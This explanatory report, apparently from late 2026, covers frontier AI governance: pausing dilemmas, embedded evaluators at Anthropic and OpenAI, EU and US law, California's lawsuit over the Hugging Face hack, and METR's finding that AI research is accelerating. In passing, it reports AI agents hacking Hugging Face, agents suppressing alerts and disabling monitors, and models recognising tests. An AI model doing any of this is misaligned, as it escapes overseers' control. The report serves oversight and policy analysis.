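Nathan Calvin, chief strategy officer at the advocacy group Encode AI, made a more detailed case against Anthropic in October. He was responding to its defence of a leaked draft bill on AI safety, but his nine complaints went well beyond the bill. In thezvi's account, four concern speed: a team designing custom chips, deals for $500 billion in computing power, heavy spending on automating AI research, and Claude "leading" 26% of Anthropic's AI development tasks. Two concern the company's safety policies, including the withdrawn promise to pause. The other three concern what it told the public and Congress. In one letter to Congress, which it later walked back, Anthropic blamed its models' break-ins on a misconfigured test rather than on misaligned goals.

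Amodei answered on 21 October with nine decisions that he said had cost Anthropic money and made AI safer. Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*, highlights the delay of Mythos. Anthropic had models of this class in February but did not make them generally available until June, when it had stronger safeguards against cyberattacks. Until then, it offered them only to selected partners working on defence. Amodei thinks the delay probably lost Anthropic a significant part of its several-month lead, but gave many companies time to secure their systems. The other decisions include the strict biological filters, support for California's safety law, and support for limits on chip exports to China, even though some of the industry partners Anthropic depends on disagree with those limits.

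Amodei described the speed-related items on Calvin's list as ordinary business that predated his own call for a slower pace, and defended the policy changes as necessary for flexibility. He conceded that Anthropic could have handled the last three items better, and took responsibility for them. thezvi accepts that the sacrifices on Amodei's list were costly, but thinks other considerations forced Anthropic to make several of them.

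Both lists can be accurate. Amodei's list shows that Anthropic will give up revenue for safety, which a company that cared only about profit would not do. But most of the sacrifices on it protect against misuse or support regulation, and none of the nine is a decision to slow Anthropic's own research. Holding Mythos back from the public did little to prevent loss of control, since much of that danger comes from a company's use of its own models. Calvin's complaints about speed are more relevant to that danger, and Amodei's answer to them is the weakest part of his reply. Spending that counts as ordinary business can still shorten the time available to build safeguards.

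### Stopping alone and stopping together

Even if leading speeds everyone up, a careful company may achieve little by stopping, as Anthropic argued when it dropped its general promise to pause. In the first example above, a careful company that closed down would remove only its own 0.1%. A temporary pause also does little if the company has only a short lead. CA23 predicts that Anthropic will have less than a month's lead to use for a pause when it matters most. If Anthropic then stopped for three months, its competitors would have the most advanced models for at least two of those months.

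The blogger Scott Alexander has made the most developed case against stopping alone, which thezvi summarises in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*. Alexander favours a global pause but thinks it probably won't happen. Without one, he argues, the outcome would depend on how careful the leading companies are, so persuading the most careful companies to close and the most careful employees to quit would make it worse. thezvi considers this Alexander's strongest point, but thinks it may not hold for a single resignation or a single company. People who quit and explain why can raise public alarm, which makes a global pause more likely. thezvi also rejects the idea that building something that might kill everyone is fine because someone else would build it anyway.

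They disagree partly about how hard alignment is. Alexander thinks a very good version of the fallback plan would succeed more than 90% of the time. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, thinks it is extremely unrealistic to expect one group to solve alignment alone with a lead of 6 to 12 months. If Habryka is right, keeping a careful company in the race achieves little, because even that company would probably fail.

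A conditional pause avoids the main weakness of pausing alone, because each company slows down only if the others do. Whether it can work depends on how much the companies think they stand to lose. Suppose two companies compete for a prize worth 100. If both race, each has an even chance of winning, but the risk of a catastrophe is 30%. If only one races, the risk is 20%, and that company wins unless there is a catastrophe. If both slow down, each has an even chance of winning and the risk is 2%. A catastrophe destroys the prize and causes each company a further loss. The table shows a company's average result for three sizes of that further loss.

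| Further cost of a catastrophe | Both race | It races alone | It slows down alone | Both slow down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 60 | −20 | 47 |
| 300 | −55 | 20 | −60 | 43 |
| 400 | −85 | 0 | −80 | 41 |

When the further cost is 100, a company does better by racing whatever the other does. Both therefore race and get 5, although both would get 47 if they slowed down. They would keep an agreement to slow down only if somebody punished cheating. At 300, slowing down is better if the other company also slows down (43 against 20), but racing is still slightly better if the other races (−55 against −60). A promise to slow down if the other does can then work without punishment, as long as each company can see that the other is keeping it. At 400, a company does better by slowing down even if the other races.

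The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes a similar model, by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, that also includes the gap between the competitors and doubt about whether the prize exists. In one outcome, the leader pauses and the company or country behind it sprints to catch up. According to the article, the sprint ends when the one behind comes to see a catastrophe as more harmful, and cutting its supply of chips is not enough to stop it. Sharing evidence about dangerous incidents with competitors may therefore do more to support a pause than trying to hold them back.

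The promise also has to be verifiable. In 1963, governments banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but left out underground tests, which other countries could not detect from a distance. From outside, a data centre training a more advanced model looks the same as one answering users' questions. Evaluators inside each company could tell the difference, which is a good reason to have them in place before anyone tries to agree on a slower pace.

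### Calls to pace the frontier

In July 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. They wrote that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down unilaterally, and that the world lacked the technical and political means to slow down together. More than 1,300 people eventually signed, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, whose text appears in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signatories asked only for the ability to slow down later, so people who thought the current pace was fine could also sign.

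In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for a slowdown for two reasons. First, AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. Second, Amodei thought the agents that attacked Hugging Face could have caused a catastrophe if they had been more capable and no better aligned. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of such agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

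Amodei's plan has three steps: embedded evaluators at every frontier company, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and then coordination with authoritarian governments, including China's. Anthropic committed to the first step on its own. The second needs government help, because competition law may forbid rivals from agreeing on how fast to develop their products. By pacing, Amodei means that companies would take enough time to align and safeguard their models, without halting training, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had.

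Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much about dangerous behaviour from them. He believes today's models are much more informative, and that an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the risk. He is probably right that researchers can learn more from current models, but a slower pace since 2023 would also have given governments and outside testers more time to prepare, which they still need.

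Other chief executives quickly supported him. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed on the need to pace the frontier and adopted the commitment to evaluators. Elon Musk of xAI wrote "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also supported him. But Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Musk later added that research was unlikely to slow, although companies could keep new abilities from the public. Withholding new abilities would help with misuse, but companies would still be running ever more capable models internally.

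President Trump rejected the idea. Within three days of the essay, he called fear of AI a "hoax", and he has said that "whoever wins AI, wins". In the example with two companies, that belief corresponds to a larger prize, which makes racing more attractive. China was not receptive either. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, describing Amodei's plan as an attempt to hold back China's AI development and preserve American dominance. The charge has some basis, because Amodei wants the US to slow down while using export controls to keep its lead.

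Later that month, the US government set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, and its accord with leading AI companies encouraged steps similar to embedded evaluators. Neither slows anyone down, but both could make a later slowdown easier to verify.

In November, Amodei still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He argued that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that powerful AI would bring great benefits, and that it can be built safely. thezvi replies that only the first of these arguments is about competition, and wants Amodei to say whether he would support a pause that included everyone.

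### Models that nobody can recall

Even an agreement among the leading companies might hold for only a few months if others publish comparable open-weight models. A company's filters, monitoring and account closures don't work on a copy that runs on someone else's computer. The model may still refuse dangerous requests because of its training, but a user with the weights can train it further until it stops refusing.

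The developer also can't take the model back. If it removes the files from its website, people can still use and share existing copies. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI could isolate the weights of the model behind most of the attack. If those weights had been public, OpenAI couldn't have isolated them or repaired a flaw in other people's copies.

How much time this leaves depends on how far open models trail the frontier. In October, Anthropic said that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting security flaws. By that account, GLM-5.3 came about eight months after Anthropic's first models of that class and about four months after their general release. Anthropic has an interest in stressing the danger from such competitors, and the gap may be larger for other skills. But if the claim is roughly right, Anthropic's safeguards on Mythos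 delayed public access to this ability by less than a year. That delay can still help if defenders use it to fix their systems.

Most of the industry wants to keep open models lightly regulated. In July, hundreds of companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft, signed a letter supporting a permissive policy, but Anthropic did not. The American Conservative's *How Anthropic Became the AI Industry's Black Sheep* suggests that Anthropic's real motive is control of the technology. Its better argument is that overly strict safeguards on closed models can hinder people trying to make systems safer. Anthropic had covertly restricted AI researchers' work with one of its models. When the researchers found out, the company disclosed the restriction but kept it in place. The article claims that security researchers now have to run their tests on open models.

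Amodei says he does not want to ban open models as a category, and supports mandatory safety testing. In *AI #179 Part 2*, thezvi argues that no law can both let anyone publish any open model and prevent catastrophic misuse. This is hard to dispute once a model is dangerous enough, but it doesn't settle which models are that dangerous.

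## Who can check the companies and make them comply?

A mandatory safety test is useful only if somebody outside the company can check the result and act on it. People who check AI companies may have the power to see evidence, publish findings, require changes or stop a model, and they can have one of these powers without the others. For example, a food inspector can look around a restaurant's kitchen, publish a hygiene rating, order the owner to replace a broken fridge, and close the place down, while a restaurant critic can only eat there and publish a review.

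The table compares the main arrangements as of early December 2026. It includes American bank examiners because Anthropic compares its outside evaluators to them.

| Arrangement | See evidence | Publish findings | Require changes | Stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US bank examiners | Nearly everything | Mostly confidential | Yes | Regulators can close the bank |
| METR at Anthropic | Almost as much as an employee | Yes, with narrow redactions | No | No |
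| SecureBio at Anthropic | One narrow topic | Only with Anthropic's approval | No | No |
| OpenAI's four assessors | Selected material | Yes, with redactions and other limits | No | No |
| White House Accord | Outside auditors, by voluntary promise | No guaranteed right | No | No |
| EU AI Act | Officials can demand documents and test models | Limited by confidentiality rules | Yes | Yes, on the EU market |
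| State AI laws in California and New York | Incident reports and company documents | Companies must publish their policies | Mostly what the company's own policy promises | No |
| California's lawsuit against OpenAI | Whatever the court makes OpenAI disclose | Through court records | If the state wins | Possibly, by court order |
| Amodei's proposed US law | Yes | Companies must disclose serious incidents | Yes | Yes |

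### Six evaluators at Anthropic

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that six METR employees were working inside the company as evaluators. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, they have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged documents or the models' architecture (their internal design). Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic fears leaks of the architecture because evaluators may also work with other companies. Anthropic generally tries to share such details when the stakes justify it.

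Until recently, outsiders mostly tested finished models shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the problems behind the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. They also cannot show whether the company's monitors cover all of its internal work, or what staff do when a monitor raises an alarm. Apollo has a stake in this, since it was preparing to become an embedded evaluator itself. But the argument is sound, because the attack took place during an internal test and one of the models involved had never been released.

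METR can publish its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic can't veto them. The company can demand redactions, but only in narrow categories that it defined beforehand. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) quotes Anthropic's assurance that METR may publicly say whether it thinks the redactions were justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what they hide. Readers can't check the missing evidence, but they can learn whether METR objects. These rights didn't cover all of METR's work at first, since Anthropic could still have vetoed METR's October review of the company's misalignment chapter.

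Only METR has this top tier of access. Evaluators in the middle tier get less information but have similar rights to publish. Those in the lowest tier investigate a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish anything. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest tier and is reviewing the August risk report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic may expand SecureBio's rights afterwards.

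The day before the announcement, METR described how it wants to carry out assessments. It proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and that they be open about redactions and limits on access. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that, for experiments on unreleased models, METR would ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions. The purpose is to work out the worst that a developer's AI agents could plausibly do.

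METR doesn't offer such assessments as assurance that a company's models are safe. It had already conceded, about an early review of Anthropic, that its methods would not work if a developer tried to game them. Giving evaluators employee-like access makes them harder to mislead, but models that recognise when they are being tested are still a problem.

Evaluators also need a way to act on what they find. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published in September, recommends continuous assessment, detailed reports at least every quarter, and a clear procedure for escalating concerns. If METR discovered that agents had disabled a monitor, it would need to know whom to call that day and what that person had to do, because a report two months later would be of little use.

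### Is METR big enough and independent enough?

"Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag. He would still rather have the six than not, but he expects that they will spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents and that some things will go unreviewed.

A rough calculation supports him. If all six spent 250 days a year only reading transcripts, at 100 a day each, they would read 150,000, or roughly one in 3,200 of the about 481 million transcripts covered by Anthropic's own search for security incidents. They will have to leave most of the reading to AI, as the investigators of the Hugging Face attack did, with mixed results. But auditors in any field rely on samples, and METR can choose what to look at. If Anthropic's staff don't know which records METR will open next, they have a reason to keep all of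 them in order.

METR's small size is easier to fix than its dependence on the companies it reviews. Mother Jones points out that METR has access only because company policy allows it. Anthropic could end the arrangement after a harsh report, and METR knows this. The best evidence that METR hasn't softened its criticism is that it published an unfavourable review of Anthropic's reasoning in May and still got much deeper access a few months later. That is reassuring about both organisations, but it doesn't show what Anthropic would do if METR concluded that a valuable model was too dangerous to use.

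Personal ties are another concern. While METR was studying automated research at Anthropic, the company offered a job to one of the report's co-authors, who declined. METR disclosed the offer and has since changed its policy to require anyone who receives such an offer to withdraw from the project. No METR employee owned shares in Anthropic at the time, but METR acknowledged in May that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, is among those who think METR isn't really independent of Anthropic, because both come from the same AI safety movement.

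METR replies that it takes no money from the companies and is open about the terms of its investigations. METR's *Featured Research* says that it accepts no payment for risk assessments, although companies give it free access to their models. The drawback is that METR has to raise money elsewhere. Its *November 2025 progress report* (2025) sought about $5 million for each of METR's main lines of work in 2026, including a regular assessment of whether the whole frontier industry poses a significant near-term risk of loss of control.

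Accenture, a consulting firm that will also evaluate Anthropic's models, has no such shortage. Clubic reports that Anthropic and Accenture each plan to spend at least $1 billion over five years in this area. But Anthropic pays Accenture directly for the first phase. Anthropic thinks the government or a dedicated fund should eventually pay for this kind of work.

A company can influence its evaluators by choosing and dismissing them, as well as by paying them. National banks in the United States pay for their own supervision through fees, but they can't choose or dismiss their examiners. A senior examiner who leaves the regulator also has to wait a year before working for a bank they were responsible for. Anthropic, by contrast, chooses its evaluators and can stop working with them.

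Bank examiners keep most of their findings confidential, but their agencies can remove a bank's executives, order it to change its practices and, in extreme cases, close it. METR can publish its findings but can't make Anthropic do anything. Anthropic admits that the comparison with banks isn't perfect.

Even strong legal powers don't guarantee that examiners will notice trouble in time. In 2012, JPMorgan Chase lost about $6 billion on trades run from its London office while dozens of federal examiners were stationed at the bank.

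### What the other companies have done

Sam Altman promised in September that outside evaluators would get "employee-like access" at OpenAI. When METR and Redwood Research tested the company's monitoring over the summer, they had extensive access, but under strict conditions. According to CNA, they had an escort on site, their OpenAI-issued devices never left the building, and they couldn't independently tell the public what OpenAI had redacted.

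On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, goes through the terms:

- Apollo Research will have a team of six at OpenAI for four months. It will assess whether models could covertly work against the company, and whether the safeguards would notice.
- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. OpenAI concedes in a footnote that this is narrower than what METR had proposed.
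- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks checking the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests. It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The two intend to follow this with about eight weeks of broader work in early 2027.
- Goodfire will study the internal workings of models during training. Its reports are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, so it is closer to a contractor than an inspector.

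Apollo's publication rules leave OpenAI with considerable control. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what an employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. For example, if an engineer mentioned that her team routinely ignores a certain alert, Apollo would have to find proof in the records OpenAI has agreed to share, or ask OpenAI to confirm the story. If OpenAI refused, Apollo could say so and explain how the refusal limited its conclusions.

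The engineer might not get to talk to Apollo. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo can speak freely only to staff whom OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches Apollo, it must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. None of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, according to Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale. OpenAI says that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

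Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired saw the announcement as a retreat from Altman's promise. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for two of the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack. According to thezvi, OpenAI said it fired the three for improperly sharing information in an outside safety collaboration. Whether or not the dismissals were fair, they give employees a reason to be careful about what they tell assessors.

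The four assessments are worthwhile, and OpenAI had no legal duty to arrange them. But as thezvi points out, none checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. OpenAI's failures before the July attack were largely failures to do so, since staff noticed warning signs but didn't report them to the right people.

Google does not appear to have announced embedded evaluators by early December. It is working on how to test a model while keeping both the test and the model secret. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a pilot that uses cryptographically secure environments for this. The approach should make test results more trustworthy, because a company can't train its model on questions it never sees. But it doesn't show outsiders how Google monitors agents that work inside the company.

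Google and Meta gave METR temporary access to internal models for its spring report on rogue deployments. xAI has given METR access and free use of its models for testing. These arrangements are useful but fall well short of a permanent team with a right to publish.

### What the law requires

The EU has the strongest legal powers over frontier models. Under its AI Act, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must assess and reduce "systemic risks", report serious incidents and protect their models from theft. The Act presumes a model is in this group if training it took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. These duties took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. It can demand documents, test models, order developers to reduce risks, and restrict or withdraw a model from the EU market. Fines can reach 3% of a company's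 global annual turnover.

Signing a voluntary code of practice is one way for companies to show that they comply with the Act. The code's safety chapter requires them to assess the risk of loss of control, state and justify beforehand their criteria for acceptable risk, and go ahead with a model only if its risks meet those criteria. This is more than any US law requires, but the code doesn't set the acceptable level of risk. A company can base its criteria mainly on a model's capabilities and never give a probability of catastrophe. Meta refused to sign the code but is still bound by the Act.

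The Act mainly covers models that companies put on the EU market. It is much less certain to apply to a model that a company uses only internally in San Francisco, and much of the danger of losing control of AI comes from such internal use.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, was the first US law to regulate frontier developers, according to Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025). The largest developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. They must report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days, and send it summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers. An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have imposed safety and testing duties on developers, but the governor vetoed it in 2024.

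SB 53 holds each company to its own policy and sets no maximum level of risk. Suppose one company's framework accepts a 1 in 100 chance of catastrophe a year, and the company meets that limit exactly. Another promises 1 in a million but achieves only 1 in 100,000. The second company is a thousand times safer, but only it has broken its framework and may have to pay a fine.

Companies can also write a legal compliance policy that is separate from their main safety policy. Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for SB 53 alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy, as thezvi notes. This can be reasonable, since lawyers and engineers need different documents, but a company could make ambitious promises in its main policy and put only the minimum in the legal one.

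New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and works in much the same way, but requires faster reporting of incidents. The final law left out a rule in the version the legislature passed in 2025, which would have forbidden developers to deploy a model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". That limit was vague, but a court could have applied it to any company, whatever the company's policy said.

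California added acts on AI auditors in 2026, and Illinois will require audits from 2028. Audits would fill a gap in laws like SB 53, because a state that relies on companies' own documents may never find out that a company is ignoring its policy. But an auditor who only compares a company's conduct with its policy can't tell whether the policy is strict enough. None of these state laws sets an acceptable level of catastrophic risk.

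### California against OpenAI

California's most forceful action against a frontier company relies on much older and more general law. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November for public nuisance and unfair competition. Bonta argues that the July hack was "entirely foreseeable" once OpenAI decided to use a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). He also claims that OpenAI's public promises about safety were deceptive.

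Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that the state wants OpenAI to monitor its models, test them in secure environments, and pay $2,500 per violation. If each of the 80 incidents that Attorney General Rob Bonta cites counted as one violation, the penalty would be $200,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. If the court instead counted each misled customer as a violation, a million of them would bring the penalty to $2.5 billion. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices it is suing over, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

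OpenAI says the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major AI company has found. It also cites the detailed reports it has published and the safeguards it has strengthened since July. OpenAI may well be right that every major company has found the problem, but that is a better argument for suing the others too than for not suing OpenAI.

The second point is more persuasive. Bonta's complaint cites OpenAI's disclosure in October that agents inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. If voluntary disclosures mainly supply evidence for lawsuits, companies will make fewer of them. That is a good reason to make such reports compulsory, so that companies can't avoid legal trouble by keeping quiet.

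A trial could take years. But if the case reaches a judgment, a court may have to decide how much precaution was enough when OpenAI ran those tests. No US legislature has decided how much precaution is enough for frontier AI.

### The White House Accord and the leaked bill

The United States had no comparable federal law by early December. On 29 September, President Trump and six companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised to maintain internal controls and to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. The Accord is voluntary, has no legal force and does not set an acceptable level of risk. It still had some effect, since ITPro quotes OpenAI as saying that the company's four new assessments support its commitments under the Accord. But a company that decides for itself what counts as independent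 assessment can keep its promise with fairly little effort.

Anthropic's position on federal law has been hard to follow. In June 2026, Amodei warned in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI was moving much faster than political institutions could. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes the proposal that Anthropic published with the essay. Qualified outsiders would have to test frontier models for dangers including loss of control, and a government agency could block or withdraw a model that posed unacceptable risk. Amodei compared this to the way US regulators inspect aircraft. The rules would apply only to developers that train very large models and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research.

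The draft bill that leaked in October was much weaker. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) describes it as an industry draft that would override certain state AI laws and let the government block a model only if it posed imminent catastrophic harm. According to Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, the draft is the only federal bill that Anthropic's lobbyists have promoted.

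A power to block a model only when harm is "imminent" would be nearly useless against sabotage by a misaligned model, because the catastrophe might not follow until a year later. By then, blocking the original model could be pointless.

Bullock thinks Anthropic now treats the bill as a mistake, but he doesn't believe that explanation. He thinks the company's lobbying is consistent with wanting as little democratic oversight as possible.

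### Amodei's five principles

On 30 November, Amodei published what he called "an early outline" of federal legislation. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) lists five principles for companies at or near the frontier:

1. A company must assess the risks before it starts to train a new frontier model or use it internally, as well as before release. It must also publicly disclose serious incidents caused by its models.
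2. A government agency, or outsiders whom the government has approved, must test and audit the models. If a model poses an unacceptable risk to society, the authorities can stop its training, internal use or release under clear procedures.
3. Companies must admit independent evaluators with access close to an employee's.
4. After training a much more capable model, a company must wait about 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the next generation. The regulator can extend the wait.
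5. Models at a given level of ability must meet matching standards of safety and security, or the authorities can block their training and use.

Amodei wants the law to set a minimum that states could exceed in most areas. A company that complied would still be liable for harm it caused by failing to take reasonable care.

Amodei's proposal, which also covers internal use and training, would give public authorities the power to require changes and stop models, which US regulators now lack. But he doesn't say how much risk is "unacceptable", so the agency would have to decide, probably relying mainly on the company's own assessment. thezvi supports most of the principles but thinks a company could easily game the required risk reports, and asks who would decide whether they were good enough.

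The waiting period is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors without human involvement. It gives researchers time to study each model before it helps build the next. A 90-day wait between generations would allow at most about four a year, and a 60-day wait about six. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety nonprofit, considers the proposed waits too short and says nothing in the plan would stop progress from accelerating dramatically. Four to six generations a year would indeed be very fast if each is a large step.

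Anthropic is trying a shorter wait of 14 days, which would allow as many as 26 generations a year. During the wait, it can still use a new model for safety and security research, once it has confirmed that internal use is safe. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* compares the measure to a control rod, which slows a nuclear reaction. Two weeks won't slow development much, but the trial may show whether a company can keep its best model from its researchers when they badly want to use it.

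Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, make the deeper objection that nobody knows how to reliably determine how dangerous a future model will be, so judging models one at a time will fail. Companies might then continue dangerous work with the government's approval. This risk is real, especially if the agency has to approve any model it can't prove is dangerous. A law could reduce the risk by requiring the company to show that its model is safe enough, and by making weak evidence a reason to refuse approval.

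The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, would go much further. It would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal rules were in place. Nobody would need to judge each model's risk during the pause, but someone would still have to write the rules that would end it and decide which systems surpass human abilities.

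Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027. Amodei has promised to make getting his five principles passed one of his top priorities. Bullock predicts that Anthropic will instead oppose strong safety laws. As an easy way to prove him wrong, he suggests writing the bill that Amodei's essay describes and asking Anthropic to say publicly whether it supports it. Even with Anthropic's support, the bill would need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both houses.

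## What would count as adequate progress, and is it happening?

An agency with the power to stop a model would still have to judge, year after year, whether the industry was getting safer. Progress means falling residual risk. Companies tend to report what they have done instead, such as hiring more safety staff, adding monitors or publishing another report, but the risk from their models can rise even in a year when they do all of these things.

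### When does the total risk stay small?

Yearly risk changes for two main reasons. More capable models raise it and better safeguards lower it. Let g be the factor by which a year of capability growth multiplies the risk, and s the factor by which a year of better safeguards multiplies it. If this year's risk is r, next year's is r × gs, the year after that it is r × (gs)², and so on. While the risks are small, the total is roughly their sum:

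r × (1 + gs + (gs)² + (gs)³ + …)

If gs is below 1, the sum never exceeds r ÷ (1 − gs), however long AI is in use. If gs stays at 1 or above, the sum grows without limit and a catastrophe eventually becomes nearly certain. The table starts from an invented risk of 0.1% in the first year.

| g × s | Total after 5 years | Total after 10 years | Total over all time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.1% | 72% | Certain soon afterwards |
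| 1 | 0.5% | 1% | Slowly approaches certainty |
| 0.9 | 0.4% | 0.7% | 1% |
| 0.5 | 0.19% | 0.2% | 0.2% |

A product below 1 is necessary but may not be enough. If the product is 0.9, the total risk is ten times the first year's risk, so an industry that started at 1% a year would face a total risk of nearly 10%.

The pace of research affects both g and s. Suppose a normal year of capability growth triples the risk and a normal year of safety work multiplies it by 0.3, so gs is 0.9. If only capability research doubles its pace, g becomes 9 and gs rises to 2.7. If safety research doubles its pace too, s becomes 0.09 and gs falls to 0.81. But if s had started at 0.4, doubling the pace of both would raise gs from 1.2 to 1.44. Using AI to speed up both kinds of research equally therefore helps only if gs was already below 1.

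Real risk may not grow this smoothly. It could stay close to zero until models become able to escape control, then jump within months. In that case, people could infer very little from the trend before the jump.

### How fast are capabilities growing?

The most detailed evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Four METR researchers worked on it from 12 August to 29 October. They asked whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, how much of any acceleration came from AI, and whether anything was likely to slow it down. thezvi quotes METR's list of its sources, which included scores for unreleased models, measures of training efficiency and computing power, staff numbers, internal surveys and about 15 interviews. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld data it considered too sensitive.

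The main public result uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests into one number. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. After weighing all the evidence, METR also estimated that overall progress had become about twice as fast, but it would not be surprised if the true figure were close to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

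METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Its best guess, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), is that AI accounts for about 80% of it. On a simple reading, if the pace doubled, it would have risen by only 20% without AI. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, adds that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration but can't explain why it lasted. The acceleration also began at about the time Claude became able to write code unaided for hours, which is suggestive, though other things at Anthropic changed that autumn too.

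Anthropic's staff gave far higher figures in informal polls. Users of its most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, twice what they had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, partly because individual productivity gains don't equal company-wide gains. If AI makes half of a researcher's work 12 times as fast and leaves the other half unchanged, the whole job goes only about 1.8 times as fast.

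METR saw no sign that a shortage of computing power, data or new ideas would stop progress in the next 12 months, though it changed its mind about these obstacles several times during the study. Sam McCandlish, who leads much of Anthropic's safety work, agreed with many of METR's conclusions. In a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces, he wrote that the speed of progress determines how quickly the risks from advanced models increase, which is g in the formula.

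### How solid is the doubling?

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR's full report was about 100 pages, and the public version has a table showing which important evidence METR could and couldn't discuss. Even with all the evidence, researchers at both organisations were unsure how to interpret much of it. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR's team disagreed on some points.

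Rodriguez considers the philosopher Toby Ord's objection the strongest. Mythos came from a much larger training run, and larger runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability. If we allow for that jump, the scores show an acceleration of only about 1.4 times. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replies that the scores were never METR's main reason for its conclusion and are simply the part that Anthropic didn't redact. He may well be right, but readers can't check this because the rest of the evidence is redacted.

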